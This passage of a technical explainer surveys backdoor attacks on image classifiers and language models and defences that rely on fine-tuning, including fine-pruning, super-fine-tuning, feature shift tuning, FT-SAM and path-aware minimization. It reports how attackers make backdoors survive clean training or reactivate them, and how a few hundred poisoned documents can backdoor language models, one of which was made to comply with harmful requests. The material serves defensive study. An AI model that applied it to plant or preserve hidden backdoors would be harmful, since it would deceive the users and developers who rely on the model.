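| Faces | Original | 97.8 / 100 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.8 / 0 |
| Faces | Adapted | 97.4 / 99.8 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.7 / 0 |
| Speech | Original | 99.0 / 77.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.8 / 2.0 |
| Speech | Adapted | 98.8 / 78.0 | 98.8 / 52.0 | 98.6 / 0 |
| Traffic signs | Original | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | Adapted | 82.0 / 89.9 | 87.2 / 41.9 | 87.4 / 36.6 |

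For traffic signs, the attack success rate is the share of a network's clean accuracy that is lost when the trigger is present. Any wrong answer counts, so even a network with no backdoor scores above zero. The one in BadNets would score about 9% by this formula with a yellow square on the signs. The 28.8% that remains after fine-pruning therefore overstates how much of the backdoor is left.

The traffic-sign results fit the dormant-neuron explanation. Fine-tuning alone barely weakened the original backdoor but more than halved the success rate of the adapted one, which shares its neurons with the ordinary task. The speech results count against the explanation, because the adapted backdoor survived fine-tuning slightly better than the original. Liu and colleagues say that fine-tuning alone works as well as fine-pruning against the adapted attack. That is true for faces and nearly true for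 traffic signs, but for speech the attack succeeded 52.0% of the time after fine-tuning alone and 0% after fine-pruning.

The face results are the hardest to explain. Fine-tuning alone completely erased the original sunglasses backdoor, even though Liu and colleagues found neurons in that network that responded to the sunglasses but, on average, not to clean faces. If some of the 1,283 people wear glasses in their clean photographs, those photographs may activate the trigger neurons a little, even if most clean photographs don't. Training on them with correct labels would then weaken the backdoor. This is only a guess, but it agrees with the 2021 study, in which including people with eyeglasses in the clean data made the sunglasses backdoor more specific.

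Fine-pruning is also fast. Liu and colleagues report that fine-tuning took a few minutes on their networks, while training a large network from scratch can take days. They don't guarantee that fine-pruning always works. Fine-tuning continues training from weights that the attacker chose, so the attacker needs to find weights that work well on clean data, still contain the backdoor, and are close to where fine-tuning will stop.

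### Loss curves between the old weights and the new ones

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, examined how far fine-tuning moves a network from such a starting point. They tracked the clean loss, which is the usual loss on ordinary pictures, and the backdoor loss, which treats the target label as the right answer for pictures with the trigger. The backdoor loss is low while the backdoor works and high once it is gone. A defender wants a low clean loss and a high backdoor loss, but fine-tuning lowers the clean loss and is not designed to raise the backdoor loss.

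Let W₀ be the weights of the backdoored network and W₁ the weights after fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues measured both losses along the straight line through these two points:

W(r) = W₀ + r·(W₁ − W₀)

At r = 0 the network is the original, at r = 1 it is the fine-tuned one, and at r = 2 it has moved twice as far in the same direction. They did this for four attacks: BadNets, WaNet, the input-aware attack and SSBA, which gives every picture its own faint pattern. They fine-tuned on all the clean data available, so a shortage of data could not explain a failure.

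From r = 0 to r = 1, the clean loss fell for all four attacks, but the backdoor loss rose clearly only for BadNets. It stayed low for the other three, so those fine-tuned networks still contained working backdoors. Fine-tuning had changed the networks in a useful direction, but not far enough. Beyond r = 1, the backdoor loss rose substantially and the attack success rate dropped, while the clean loss hardly changed.

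In the toy model, suppose that the weights are shared, so that clean training does change v, and fine-tuning lowers it from 8 to 5. The probability of the target label is then 73%, and the backdoor still works. Lowering v by the same amount again, to 2, would reduce the probability to 12%. But the model already labels the clean photographs correctly, so fitting them doesn't require that second change.

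Wei and colleagues also give a formula. If W₀ is a minimum of the backdoor loss, then near that point

rise in backdoor loss ≈ ½ · c · r² · D²

where D is the distance between W₀ and W₁, and c measures how sharply the backdoor loss curves upwards in that direction. Moving twice as far makes the loss rise four times as much. The assumption is only approximately true, since the attacker's training minimises the sum of the two losses instead of the backdoor loss alone. The formula also gives no reason why BadNets should be the exception.

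A defender without the trigger could not simply copy this experiment and continue to r = 2, because plotting the backdoor loss requires the trigger. Without that plot, the defender could not tell how far to continue.

### Seven attacks after the same fine-tuning

In a separate test, Wei and colleagues gave the defender clean pictures equal in number to 5% of the training data, or 2,500 pictures for CIFAR-10. The attacker had poisoned 10% of the data. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

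| Attack | Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 95.0 | 1.5 | 57.1 |
| Input-aware | Different patch for every picture | 98.3 | 1.7 | 0.04 |
| SIG | Wave pattern, correct labels | 98.3 | 2.4 | 26.2 |
| *WaNet* | Slight warp | 89.7 | 17.1 | 1.1 |
| SSBA | Different faint pattern for every picture | 97.9 | 74.8 | 83.5 |
| LF | Smooth pattern over the picture | 99.3 | 78.4 | 99.0 |
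| Blended | Faint image over the picture | 99.9 | 96.1 | 99.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning nearly removed three of the seven backdoors but barely affected the one with the blended trigger. That trigger and the sunglasses trigger, whose backdoor Liu and colleagues erased, both come from the 2017 face study. Two triggers from the same paper can therefore give opposite results, although the networks and data also differed.

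These figures are hard to reconcile with the loss curves, where the input-aware backdoor survived fine-tuning on far more data. The two tests may also have differed in other settings. They show at least that neither the name of an attack nor the amount of clean data is enough to predict whether fine-tuning will remove the backdoor.

Fine-pruning did worse here than fine-tuning alone. Attacks still succeeded 52.3% of the time on average after fine-pruning, compared with 38.9% after fine-tuning. For BadNets, the attack that inspired fine-pruning, the rates were 57.1% and 1.5%. In the 2018 comparison, fine-pruning had matched or beaten fine-tuning on every network. Its advantage depends on the backdoor using neurons that stay inactive on clean data and are in the layer the defender prunes. Xu, Koffas and colleagues showed with their Grond attack that an attacker can spread a backdoor over many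 neurons instead.

### Backdoors written into the last layers

All these backdoors came from training on poisoned data. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (May 2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues instead assume a dishonest supplier who directly changes the weights in a trained network's fully connected layers. Three detection programs did little better than guessing at distinguishing these networks from clean ones with ordinary noise in the same weights. A customer might well fine-tune as a precaution, without knowing whether the network contains a backdoor.

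The researchers tested this with three types of network on three image datasets. ConvNet is a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 is a larger one, and the vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. The defender trained only the fully connected layers, using roughly 390 to 730 clean images for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. The table gives attack success rates as average percentages over ten runs. The third column shows how often the trigger produced the target label in a network without a backdoor.

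| Pictures | Network | No backdoor | Backdoor, before fine-tuning | Backdoor, after 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 0.3 | 99.5 | above 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1.8 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 18.6 | 99.6 | above 99 |
| House numbers | ConvNet | 28.6 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 0.9 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| House numbers | Vision transformer | 0.4 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
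| German traffic signs | ConvNet | 11.6 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| German traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 2.8 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| German traffic signs | Vision transformer | 1.2 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

Fine-tuning had almost no effect in two of the three CIFAR-10 networks. It nearly eliminated the backdoor in ResNet-18 on house numbers and ConvNet on traffic signs. The 4.9% success rate that remained in ConvNet is lower than the 11.6% that the same kind of trigger achieves without a backdoor. The averages for traffic signs are less certain because success rates before fine-tuning varied between runs, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 percentage points.

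### Why recovering accuracy is no reassurance

The supplier's changes also lowered clean accuracy, and fine-tuning quickly restored it. After one epoch on CIFAR-10, ConvNet's clean accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the 80.2% of the network without a backdoor, but the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. After one epoch on house numbers, ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose from 85.2% to 92.9%, and the backdoor faded. A customer who watched clean accuracy would have seen a similar improvement in both cases.

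Choudhary and colleagues say that this recovery in accuracy creates a "false sense of security". The clean pictures expose the errors that had lowered accuracy, but not the errors that the trigger causes.

Dunnett and colleagues describe the same difficulty in their benchmark of 16 methods for removing backdoors. Defenders cannot measure the attack success rate, so they cannot use it to choose the learning rate or decide when to stop. Dunnett and colleagues also point out that a low success rate does not mean the network is fully repaired, because it may no longer give the attacker's answer but still misclassify pictures with the trigger. They therefore measured how often each repaired network labeled such pictures correctly, and the results varied greatly even for the best methods. In the lock example, a stranger in red-framed glasses might no longer pass for the director, but an employee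 in the same glasses might still be locked out of the meeting rooms.

### Learning rate, clean data, architecture and the attacker's preparation

A higher learning rate makes fine-tuning move the weights further. In the toy model, raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 makes weight decay ten times as fast, so after 10,000 steps v falls to about 4.9 and the triggered probability to about 70%. In a real network, the larger effect probably comes from bigger changes to shared weights. Judging by the loss curves, these changes can push the network out of the region where the backdoor works, but large enough changes also destroy what the network has usefully learned. Liu and colleagues point out that adding enough noise to the weights before fine-tuning would amount to training from scratch.

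Smaller disturbances to the weights may not have a lasting effect. *PBP* (2024) studied networks that classify software as harmless or malicious. Its defence disturbs the weights and then fine-tunes the network, but when the fine-tuning was ordinary training on clean data, the network often returned to its backdoored behaviour. This cannot happen in the toy model, where clean data leave v unchanged. In the real networks, the clean task and the backdoor presumably shared weights, so restoring one also restored the other.

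More clean data mainly protects accuracy. According to *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, a small set may not represent the full range of the original training data, and training every layer on it risks overfitting, which means fitting those few examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones. Dunnett and colleagues gave the defender 2, 10 or 100 pictures per class and found that several methods based on fine-tuning lost much more clean accuracy when pictures were scarce. A larger set might also happen to include objects that resemble the trigger. But the loss curves show that three backdoors survived even when the defender had all the clean data, so more data alone does not reliably remove a backdoor.

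In the 2026 results, the picture collection evidently mattered as much as the network in whether a backdoor survived. The vision transformer kept more than half of its backdoor's success on every collection, perhaps because its clean accuracy was already close to that of a network without a backdoor, so training had few errors to correct. That cannot explain why the backdoor survived in ConvNet on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy had dropped by six points. The same ConvNet design lost its backdoor on traffic signs. Dunnett and colleagues likewise found that most methods gave inconsistent results across networks and picture collections.

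Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on how the attacker made it. Dunnett and colleagues found blended patterns and SSBA the hardest to remove, which agrees with the figures from Wei and colleagues. An attacker who controls the training can also prepare for fine-tuning by looking for weights around which the loss is flat, so that moderate changes to the weights barely raise it. This makes c small in the formula for the backdoor loss.

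Wei and colleagues tested this preparation at three strengths. After fine-tuning, the BadNets backdoor still worked 26.3%, 33.0% and 71.2% of the time, compared with 1.5% without the preparation. The preparation did not help the other two attacks they tried. The WaNet backdoor worked 16 to 21% of the time, about the same as without it, and the blended backdoor worked 72 to 83% of the time, down from 96.1% without it.

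## Whether stronger fine-tuning removes backdoors

The loss curves of Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning often fails because it leaves the weights too close to their starting values. A defender could therefore try fine-tuning that moves them further. Sha, He and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* that a well-chosen learning rate is enough.

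### A learning rate that rises and falls

When Sha and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored networks at a learning rate of 0.1, the backdoors disappeared within one epoch, but clean accuracy fell. At low rates accuracy stayed high, but the backdoors often survived. Their method, super-fine-tuning, alternates between high and low rates:

1. Raise the learning rate steadily from 0.0003 to 0.1, then bring it back down.
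2. Repeat this cycle for the first ten epochs.
3. In the remaining epochs, let the rate rise only to 0.001 in each cycle.

The high rates disrupt the backdoor, and the low rates restore accuracy on clean images.

The researchers considered three kinds of customer: one who adds a classifier to a downloaded image encoder, one who adapts a finished classifier to a new task, and one who keeps the original task, as the owner of the face recognition lock would. In each case the attacker had poisoned 10% of the data, and the customer trained every layer on clean images. The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, for one example of each.

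| Situation | Attack | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Super-fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | BadEncoder | 99.8 | 12.7 after 1 epoch | – |
| Classifier, CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 94.5 | 22.1 after 100 epochs | 9.6 after 3 epochs |
| Classifier, CIFAR-10 throughout | Blended | 99.8 | 97.8 after 100 epochs | 8.1 |

CIFAR-10 and STL-10 each have ten classes, so a network without a backdoor would have a success rate of about 10% if the test includes pictures from the target class. By that standard, super-fine-tuning removed both backdoors completely, and clean accuracy was still close to 94%.

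BadEncoder, much like the latent backdoor of Yao and colleagues, gives triggered pictures nearly the same internal representation as a chosen target picture. Its designers assumed that the customer would freeze the encoder, so the encoder result offers little reassurance about attacks designed for full fine-tuning. One such attack, published by Jin and colleagues in 2026, survived full fine-tuning.

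In the third situation, the defender also had a clean version of the whole training set. Someone with 50,000 clean pictures could train a new network from scratch, so super-fine-tuning mainly saves time. Sha and colleagues report that it took about five minutes on one graphics processor.

They then tried smaller clean sets. With 20% of the training data, the Blended attack's success rate still fell to 4.4%. With 10%, which is at the upper end of what defenders usually have, it stayed at 95.4%. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 made the method work again in almost all cases, but lowered clean accuracy on this network from 91.9% to 88.1%. A defender who didn't know the trigger could not have known that the lower peak had failed.

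### Fewer poisoned pictures, more stubborn backdoors

All these networks were trained on data in which one picture in ten was poisoned. The rate is just under 0.5% in the lock example and was about 0.01% in the 2017 face study. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found that a backdoor is harder to erase when it rests on fewer poisoned examples.

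Researchers inserted backdoors into CIFAR-10 networks at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, using BadNets, Blended, SSBA and the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues. Then they either fine-tuned the whole network on clean images or trained only its last layer.

Both methods worked at poisoning rates of 10% or more. Training only the last layer reduced the success rate of every attack to below 5% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. At a 5% poisoning rate, both methods failed against every attack except the label-consistent one, and at 1% they failed against that one too. For example, at 1% the BadNets backdoor still worked 99.8% of the time after full fine-tuning.

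Fine-tuning can fail even when 10% of the training data is poisoned. Wei and colleagues also poisoned 10%, and their Blended backdoor still worked 96.1% of the time after fine-tuning, close to the 97.8% that Sha and colleagues measured. The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. For ordinary fine-tuning, Sha and colleagues kept the original training rate of 0.001, while Min and colleagues used 0.01 to 0.03 for the whole network and 0.3 to 0.7 for the last layer alone. Min and colleagues did not test super-fine-tuning, so their results do not show whether it would also fail when 1% of the data is poisoned.

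### Triggered pictures that look like the target class

To find out why the poisoning rate matters, Min and colleagues looked at the representations that the last layer receives. They plotted these with t-SNE, which draws long lists of numbers as points on a flat map, generally placing similar lists close together. In a network with a Blended backdoor at a 10% poisoning rate, pictures with the trigger formed a separate group. At 1%, they were mixed in with clean pictures of the target class.

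A new last layer can treat the triggered pictures differently from the target class if they occupy their own region in feature space. If they are mixed in with the target class, any last layer that recognises clean photographs of the director will also identify a stranger in the red-framed glasses as the director. An ordinary backdoor then resembles a latent one, and training on clean photographs of the director helps keep it working.

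This explains the failures better than the successes. When the trigger has its own region, clean pictures provide little information about how the last layer should classify that region. The toy model's trigger weight was in a similar situation, and it hardly changed. The high learning rates probably helped in the successful cases by changing the last layer enough to disrupt its outputs even for pictures unlike those in the clean set. The maps are limited evidence because they show only one attack and t-SNE can distort distances.

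Min and colleagues tested the diagnosis by forcing the internal representations to change. In one trial, they gave the network a new, random last layer, froze it, and trained only the feature extractor, which had to rearrange its output to suit the new layer. The attack succeeded much less often, but clean accuracy fell by nearly three points because a random last layer is a poor classifier. In the other trial, they also started with a random last layer but trained the whole network. Accuracy was better, but the representations changed less and more of the backdoor remained.

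### Feature shift tuning

Their final method, feature shift tuning, lets the last layer learn but pushes it away from its old weights. It works as follows:

1. Replace the last layer's weights with random numbers and keep the feature extractor.
2. Train the whole network on clean pictures, with an added penalty if the new last layer resembles the old one.
3. After every training step, rescale the last layer's weights so that their overall length equals that of the old ones.

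The quantity to minimise is

L(clean pictures) + α·(w · w_old), with ‖w‖ = ‖w_old‖

where L is the usual cross-entropy loss, w the last layer's current weights, w_old its original weights, and α the strength of the penalty. Suppose the last layer had only two weights and w_old were (3, 4), which has length 5. The product w · w_old is then 25 if w is the same, 0 if it is at right angles and −25 if it points the opposite way. Without the third step, training could choose (−30, −40) and lower the product to −250 just by making the weights larger.

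With a random last layer, the network also gets most clean pictures wrong at first, so the early training steps are large.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent for a poisoning rate of 1%. The defender had 1,000 clean pictures, or 2% of the training data.

| Attack | No defence | Last layer only | Whole network | New last layer, frozen | New last layer, all trained | Feature shift tuning |
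|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 3.2 | 16.7 | 0.01 |
| Blended | 98.1 | 99.0 | 82.4 | 8.5 | 61.2 | 0.2 |
| SSBA | 79.5 | 82.4 | 30.2 | 5.6 | 21.0 | 0.6 |
| Label-consistent | 99.2 | 100 | 94.8 | 65.0 | 89.9 | 0.3 |
| Average clean accuracy | 94.7 | 94.2 | 92.6 | 91.8 | 93.6 | 93.3 |

Feature shift tuning took ten epochs on CIFAR-10, and attack success stayed below 2% overall even with only 50 clean pictures. It also lowered the success rate of Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to mix triggered and clean representations, from 83.0% to 1.4%.

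The method lowered clean accuracy more on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Clean accuracy fell from 85.2% to 79.7%, while average attack success fell from 95.4% to 0.2%. How well the method works also depends on the network's design. VGG-19 ends in more than one fully connected layer, and replacing only the last one did not remove the backdoors, so Min and colleagues had to apply the method to all of them.

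### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) proposes FT-SAM, a different way to change the weights using clean pictures. According to Dunnett and colleagues, the method is based on the observations that ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes the size of the weights and that neurons with large weights tend to react more strongly to the trigger.

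At each step, FT-SAM looks for a small change ξ to the weights θ that raises the loss on clean pictures as much as possible. It calculates the gradient at the changed weights θ + ξ, then applies that gradient to the original ones. In symbols, it solves

minimise over θ the largest value of L(θ + ξ), where √ Σᵢ (ξᵢ / θᵢ)² ≤ ε

The limit ε is relative to the size of each weight, so a weight of 2 can change ten times as much as a weight of 0.2. With these changes, the network makes more errors on clean pictures, so the gradient is larger and training moves the weights further. Large weights can change most, so the method acts more strongly on the neurons most likely to carry the backdoor.

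FT-SAM still depends on the backdoor neurons also helping to classify clean images, because shifting a weight that matters only when the trigger is present would cause no errors on those images.

### Which methods hold up across attacks

Min and colleagues compared feature shift tuning with FT-SAM, using a simplified version of FT-SAM because the original code was not yet public. Across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded 22.1% of the time on average after the simplified FT-SAM and 0.5% after feature shift tuning. In the broader benchmark by Dunnett and colleagues, FT-SAM ranked above feature shift tuning.

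That benchmark consists of 122,236 experiments across eight attacks, three image datasets, four network designs and three poisoning rates. Only two of the 16 methods, FT-SAM and SAU, clearly improved on plain fine-tuning. SAU repeatedly searches for small changes to an image that make both the original and the current network give the same wrong answer, then trains the current network not to give it. The attack success rates for FT-SAM and SAU had low medians and varied less than those for the other methods, but both lost more clean accuracy than plain fine-tuning did.

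Feature shift tuning lowered attack success slightly more than plain fine-tuning and preserved slightly more accuracy, but it was worse at restoring the correct labels of pictures with the trigger. Its results also varied more than those of FT-SAM. The choice of networks may have hurt its results, since one of the four was a VGG-19 and it is unclear whether Dunnett and colleagues applied the method to all of that network's final layers. They also used published settings throughout, while Min and colleagues had varied the penalty strength by dataset, using 0.2 for CIFAR-10, 0.1 for German traffic signs and 0.001 for both CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. A defender who cannot measure attack success is in a position closer to that of Dunnett and colleagues, so their less favourable result is probably the better guide to practice.

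The two leading methods each worked less well against certain attacks, FT-SAM against Blended and SSBA, and SAU against SSBA and WaNet. Both did worse on tasks with more classes. SAU's results varied least across the four network designs. Overall, the newer pruning methods did not improve on Fine-Pruning, from 2018.

In the same benchmark, Dunnett and colleagues found that poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10% made little difference to most methods, although FT-SAM became noticeably less effective as the rate fell. The 2023 result could still hold, because Min and colleagues looked at plain fine-tuning on a few networks, and averages over many attacks can hide a strong effect on some of them. But the benchmark suggests that the type of attack and the image dataset often matter more than the poisoning rate.

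With 2 or 10 clean pictures per class instead of 100, FT-SAM lost much more clean accuracy and restored fewer correct labels, while SAU's performance declined less. Some pruning methods kept their accuracy even with two pictures per class, presumably because they remove parts of the network instead of retraining all of it on a tiny set. A company with only a few photographs of each employee would have reason to prefer SAU to FT-SAM, and to check clean accuracy on photographs it had not used for the repair.

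### Backdoors that come back after a few poisoned pictures

A low attack success rate shows that the trigger no longer works, but some of the backdoor may remain in the weights. In the toy model with b = −4, a trigger weight of 3 gives the target label a probability of 27%, and a weight of 0 gives it 1.8%. The attack fails in both cases. For it to succeed again, training has to raise the weight above 4, an increase of just over 1 in the first case and just over 4 in the second.

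Min, Qin and colleagues tested whether traces of a backdoor remain after cleaning in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024). They cleaned backdoored networks with five published methods, including FT-SAM and their own feature shift tuning, and then briefly retrained each network. On CIFAR-10, they retrained for five epochs on 1,000 pictures, at most ten of them poisoned. They used so few because, with more, even a network that had never had a backdoor would start to learn one.

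For comparison, they gave the same retraining to a network without a backdoor and to networks cleaned by "exact purification", in which the defender knows the trigger and trains on pictures that contain it, with their correct labels. In the toy model, this corresponds to training on the photograph of the accountant in red-framed glasses, labeled with her own name.

Each cell gives the attack success rate before and after the retraining, in per cent, for networks with an original poisoning rate of 5%.

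| Network | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never had a backdoor | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.9 / 8.1 | 0.6 / 1.3 | 0.8 / 1.3 |
| Exact purification | 0.9 / 1.1 | 3.4 / 4.9 | 0.5 / 2.5 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| FT-SAM | 2.1 / 100 | 2.0 / 78.9 | 4.8 / 72.2 | 3.1 / 97.9 |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.8 / 100 | 0.8 / 99.9 | 0.6 / 85.5 | 0.4 / 90.4 |
| Path-aware minimization | 1.1 / 3.9 | 1.7 / 2.7 | 1.2 / 3.3 | 4.9 / 8.3 |

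Before the retraining, a defender could not have told feature shift tuning from exact purification by attack success rate, but afterwards the difference was very large. The three other published methods did no better than FT-SAM and feature shift tuning, with attack success rates between 55% and 100% after retraining. The rate stayed at 8.1% or below in the network that never had a backdoor, so the poisoned pictures alone cannot explain the higher rates, and the cleaned networks must have kept something that made the backdoor easy to relearn.

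Sha and colleagues had seen a similar effect in 2022. When they poisoned 10% of the retraining data, a network cleaned of a BadNets backdoor relearned it in two epochs, while one that had never been backdoored needed seven to reach a similar success rate. How readily the backdoor returned also depended on the repair method. With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 2.3% of the time after three epochs on a network repaired by super-fine-tuning, compared with 76.3% on one repaired by a method called ABL. The large learning rates used in super-fine-tuning may therefore erase more of a backdoor than gentler repairs do. The 2024 study did not include super-fine-tuning, so the two sets of results are hard to compare.

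The network can relearn the backdoor only if someone trains it on poisoned pictures again. That could happen if the company with the lock updates the network whenever new staff join and the same dishonest insider still supplies photographs. The insider would then need only a few poisoned photographs, which are much harder to spot than the original 50.

Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors without changing the cleaned network, by adding a small calculated change to pictures that already contained the trigger. This raised attack success by about 66 percentage points on average and had little effect on networks that had never had a backdoor. However, they calculated the change using a retrained copy of the cleaned network, which an outsider would not normally have. Changes calculated for one repair method worked 32.1% of the time against networks repaired by other methods.

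### Training from a point nearer the backdoor

To explain the difference between exact purification and the other methods, Min and colleagues drew a straight line from the weights of the backdoored network, W₀, to those of the cleaned one, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁

Wei and colleagues had followed such a line past the fine-tuned network. Min and colleagues went from the cleaned network back towards the backdoored one, mixing the two networks' weights. With most repair methods, attack success exceeded 20% by about halfway. With exact purification, it stayed low until the backdoored network made up more than 80% of the mixture. The other methods had apparently moved the network only slightly beyond the point where the backdoor stopped working, so a little retraining could bring it back.

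Their remedy, path-aware minimization, tries to move the network further away. The defender first uses an existing program, BTI, to reconstruct a likely trigger, adds it to clean pictures and keeps the correct labels. Each training step then has three parts:

1. Start from the current weights W and move a distance ρ towards the backdoored weights W₀.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at that point, on clean pictures and on pictures with the reconstructed trigger.
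3. Apply this gradient to W.

FT-SAM also calculates the gradient away from the current weights, but here the shift is directly back towards the backdoor. At the shifted point the backdoor is partly active again, so pictures with the reconstructed trigger still cause errors. Training therefore keeps pushing the weights away even after the backdoor has stopped working at W. The reconstructed trigger alone is not enough, because networks repaired with BTI in the usual way relearned their backdoors as easily as the others.

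On CIFAR-10, path-aware minimization kept average attack success after retraining between 3.7% and 5.0% for three network designs. On Tiny-ImageNet, the average was higher, at 7.5% overall and 14.3% for the SSBA attack. Path-aware minimization also lowered average clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet from 73.1% to 68.2%, a larger drop than the roughly two points that Min and colleagues describe as typical.

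They also chose ρ separately for different attacks on CIFAR-10, which a defender who doesn't know the attack could not do. They report that the results depend little on ρ once it exceeds 0.3, and suggest choosing it so that clean accuracy stays above a fixed minimum. A more basic limitation is that the method depends on reconstructing the trigger. The reconstructions were good enough for the four attacks in the study, but the method has nothing useful to train on if the reconstruction misses the real trigger, as Neural Cleanse did with the bandana and the tattoos in the 2021 face study.

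## Backdoors in language models after further training

The classifiers in these experiments choose from a fixed list of labels, while a language model writes text. Fine-tuning these classifiers is optional, but a chatbot has usually gone through several rounds of training on different data before anyone uses it. A backdoor from an early round therefore has to survive the later ones, even if nobody is trying to remove it.

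### A phrase as the trigger and text as the output

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. To write an answer, it draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training loss is

L = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The training loss is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier, summed over the tokens of the answer. A poisoned sample can pair a prompt containing the trigger with the text the attacker wants the model to produce.

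A phrase is a simpler trigger than a pair of glasses because it reaches the model exactly as someone typed it. The output is harder to judge, because many differently worded answers may all do what the attacker wants, whereas a face recognition lock either identifies someone as the director or doesn't. Researchers therefore need a separate rule for each behaviour, such as whether the text is gibberish or whether the model complied with a request it should refuse. Because the model draws tokens at random, the same prompt can also produce the attacker's text on one try and an ordinary answer on the next.

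*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) counts a backdoor as removed only if the repaired model answers a prompt containing the trigger as the model would have answered the same prompt without it. As with image classifiers, an attack success rate of zero is therefore not enough. The paper's method edits the weights directly and assumes that the defender already knows the trigger.

### Training in several stages

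In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token of a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages that usually follow. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which somebody preferred.

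Preference training has two common forms. One first trains a separate reward model r to score answers, by minimising

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the other one, and σ turns a score into a probability, as in the toy model. An algorithm called PPO then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. The other form, DPO, trains the language model on the pairs directly.

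Different people can supply the data for different stages of training. Someone who publishes web pages may get text into the pretraining data, while a contractor who writes sample answers may get text into the fine-tuning data. Neither controls the later stages.

### 250 documents for every size of model

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much pretraining data an attacker has to poison. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights and biases) from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount.

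The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger, which is a harmless behaviour to test. Souly and colleagues scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. They measured gibberish by perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p per token, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict as random choices among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity increased by more than 50.

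With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest model on its standard amount of data. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data, as Manoj and Blum's theory predicts for simple classifiers.

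Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, and needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the training set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. Le Roux and colleagues had found that a face network stopped learning the trigger when poisoned photographs became too rare, so the number needed may depend on the size of the training set for some kinds of network.

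### What clean training did to these backdoors

Souly and colleagues tested whether clean data would erase a backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose pretraining they could resume from saved copies. They inserted the language-switching backdoor, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The attack's success rate started near 100% and fell slowly. How quickly it fell depended on how they had spread the poisoned samples over the training batches, but they tried only three arrangements and found no clear rule.

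In another run, Pythia trained on five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining and then on clean data for the remaining 995 steps. Attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each doubling of clean training lowered it by about the same amount. The model quickly stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, so the backdoor became harder to discover by accident while it still worked.

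Clean fine-tuning was more effective. Souly and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned samples the model had seen.

Far fewer examples were enough to weaken the backdoor when they trained the opposite behavior. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the language-switching models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples reduced attack success to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. None of these examples contained the trigger, but they trained the model to answer in English where it might have answered in German. Ordinary web text rarely does that, which may be why billions of tokens of it had less effect. The tests also used different training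 settings, so the comparison is only rough.

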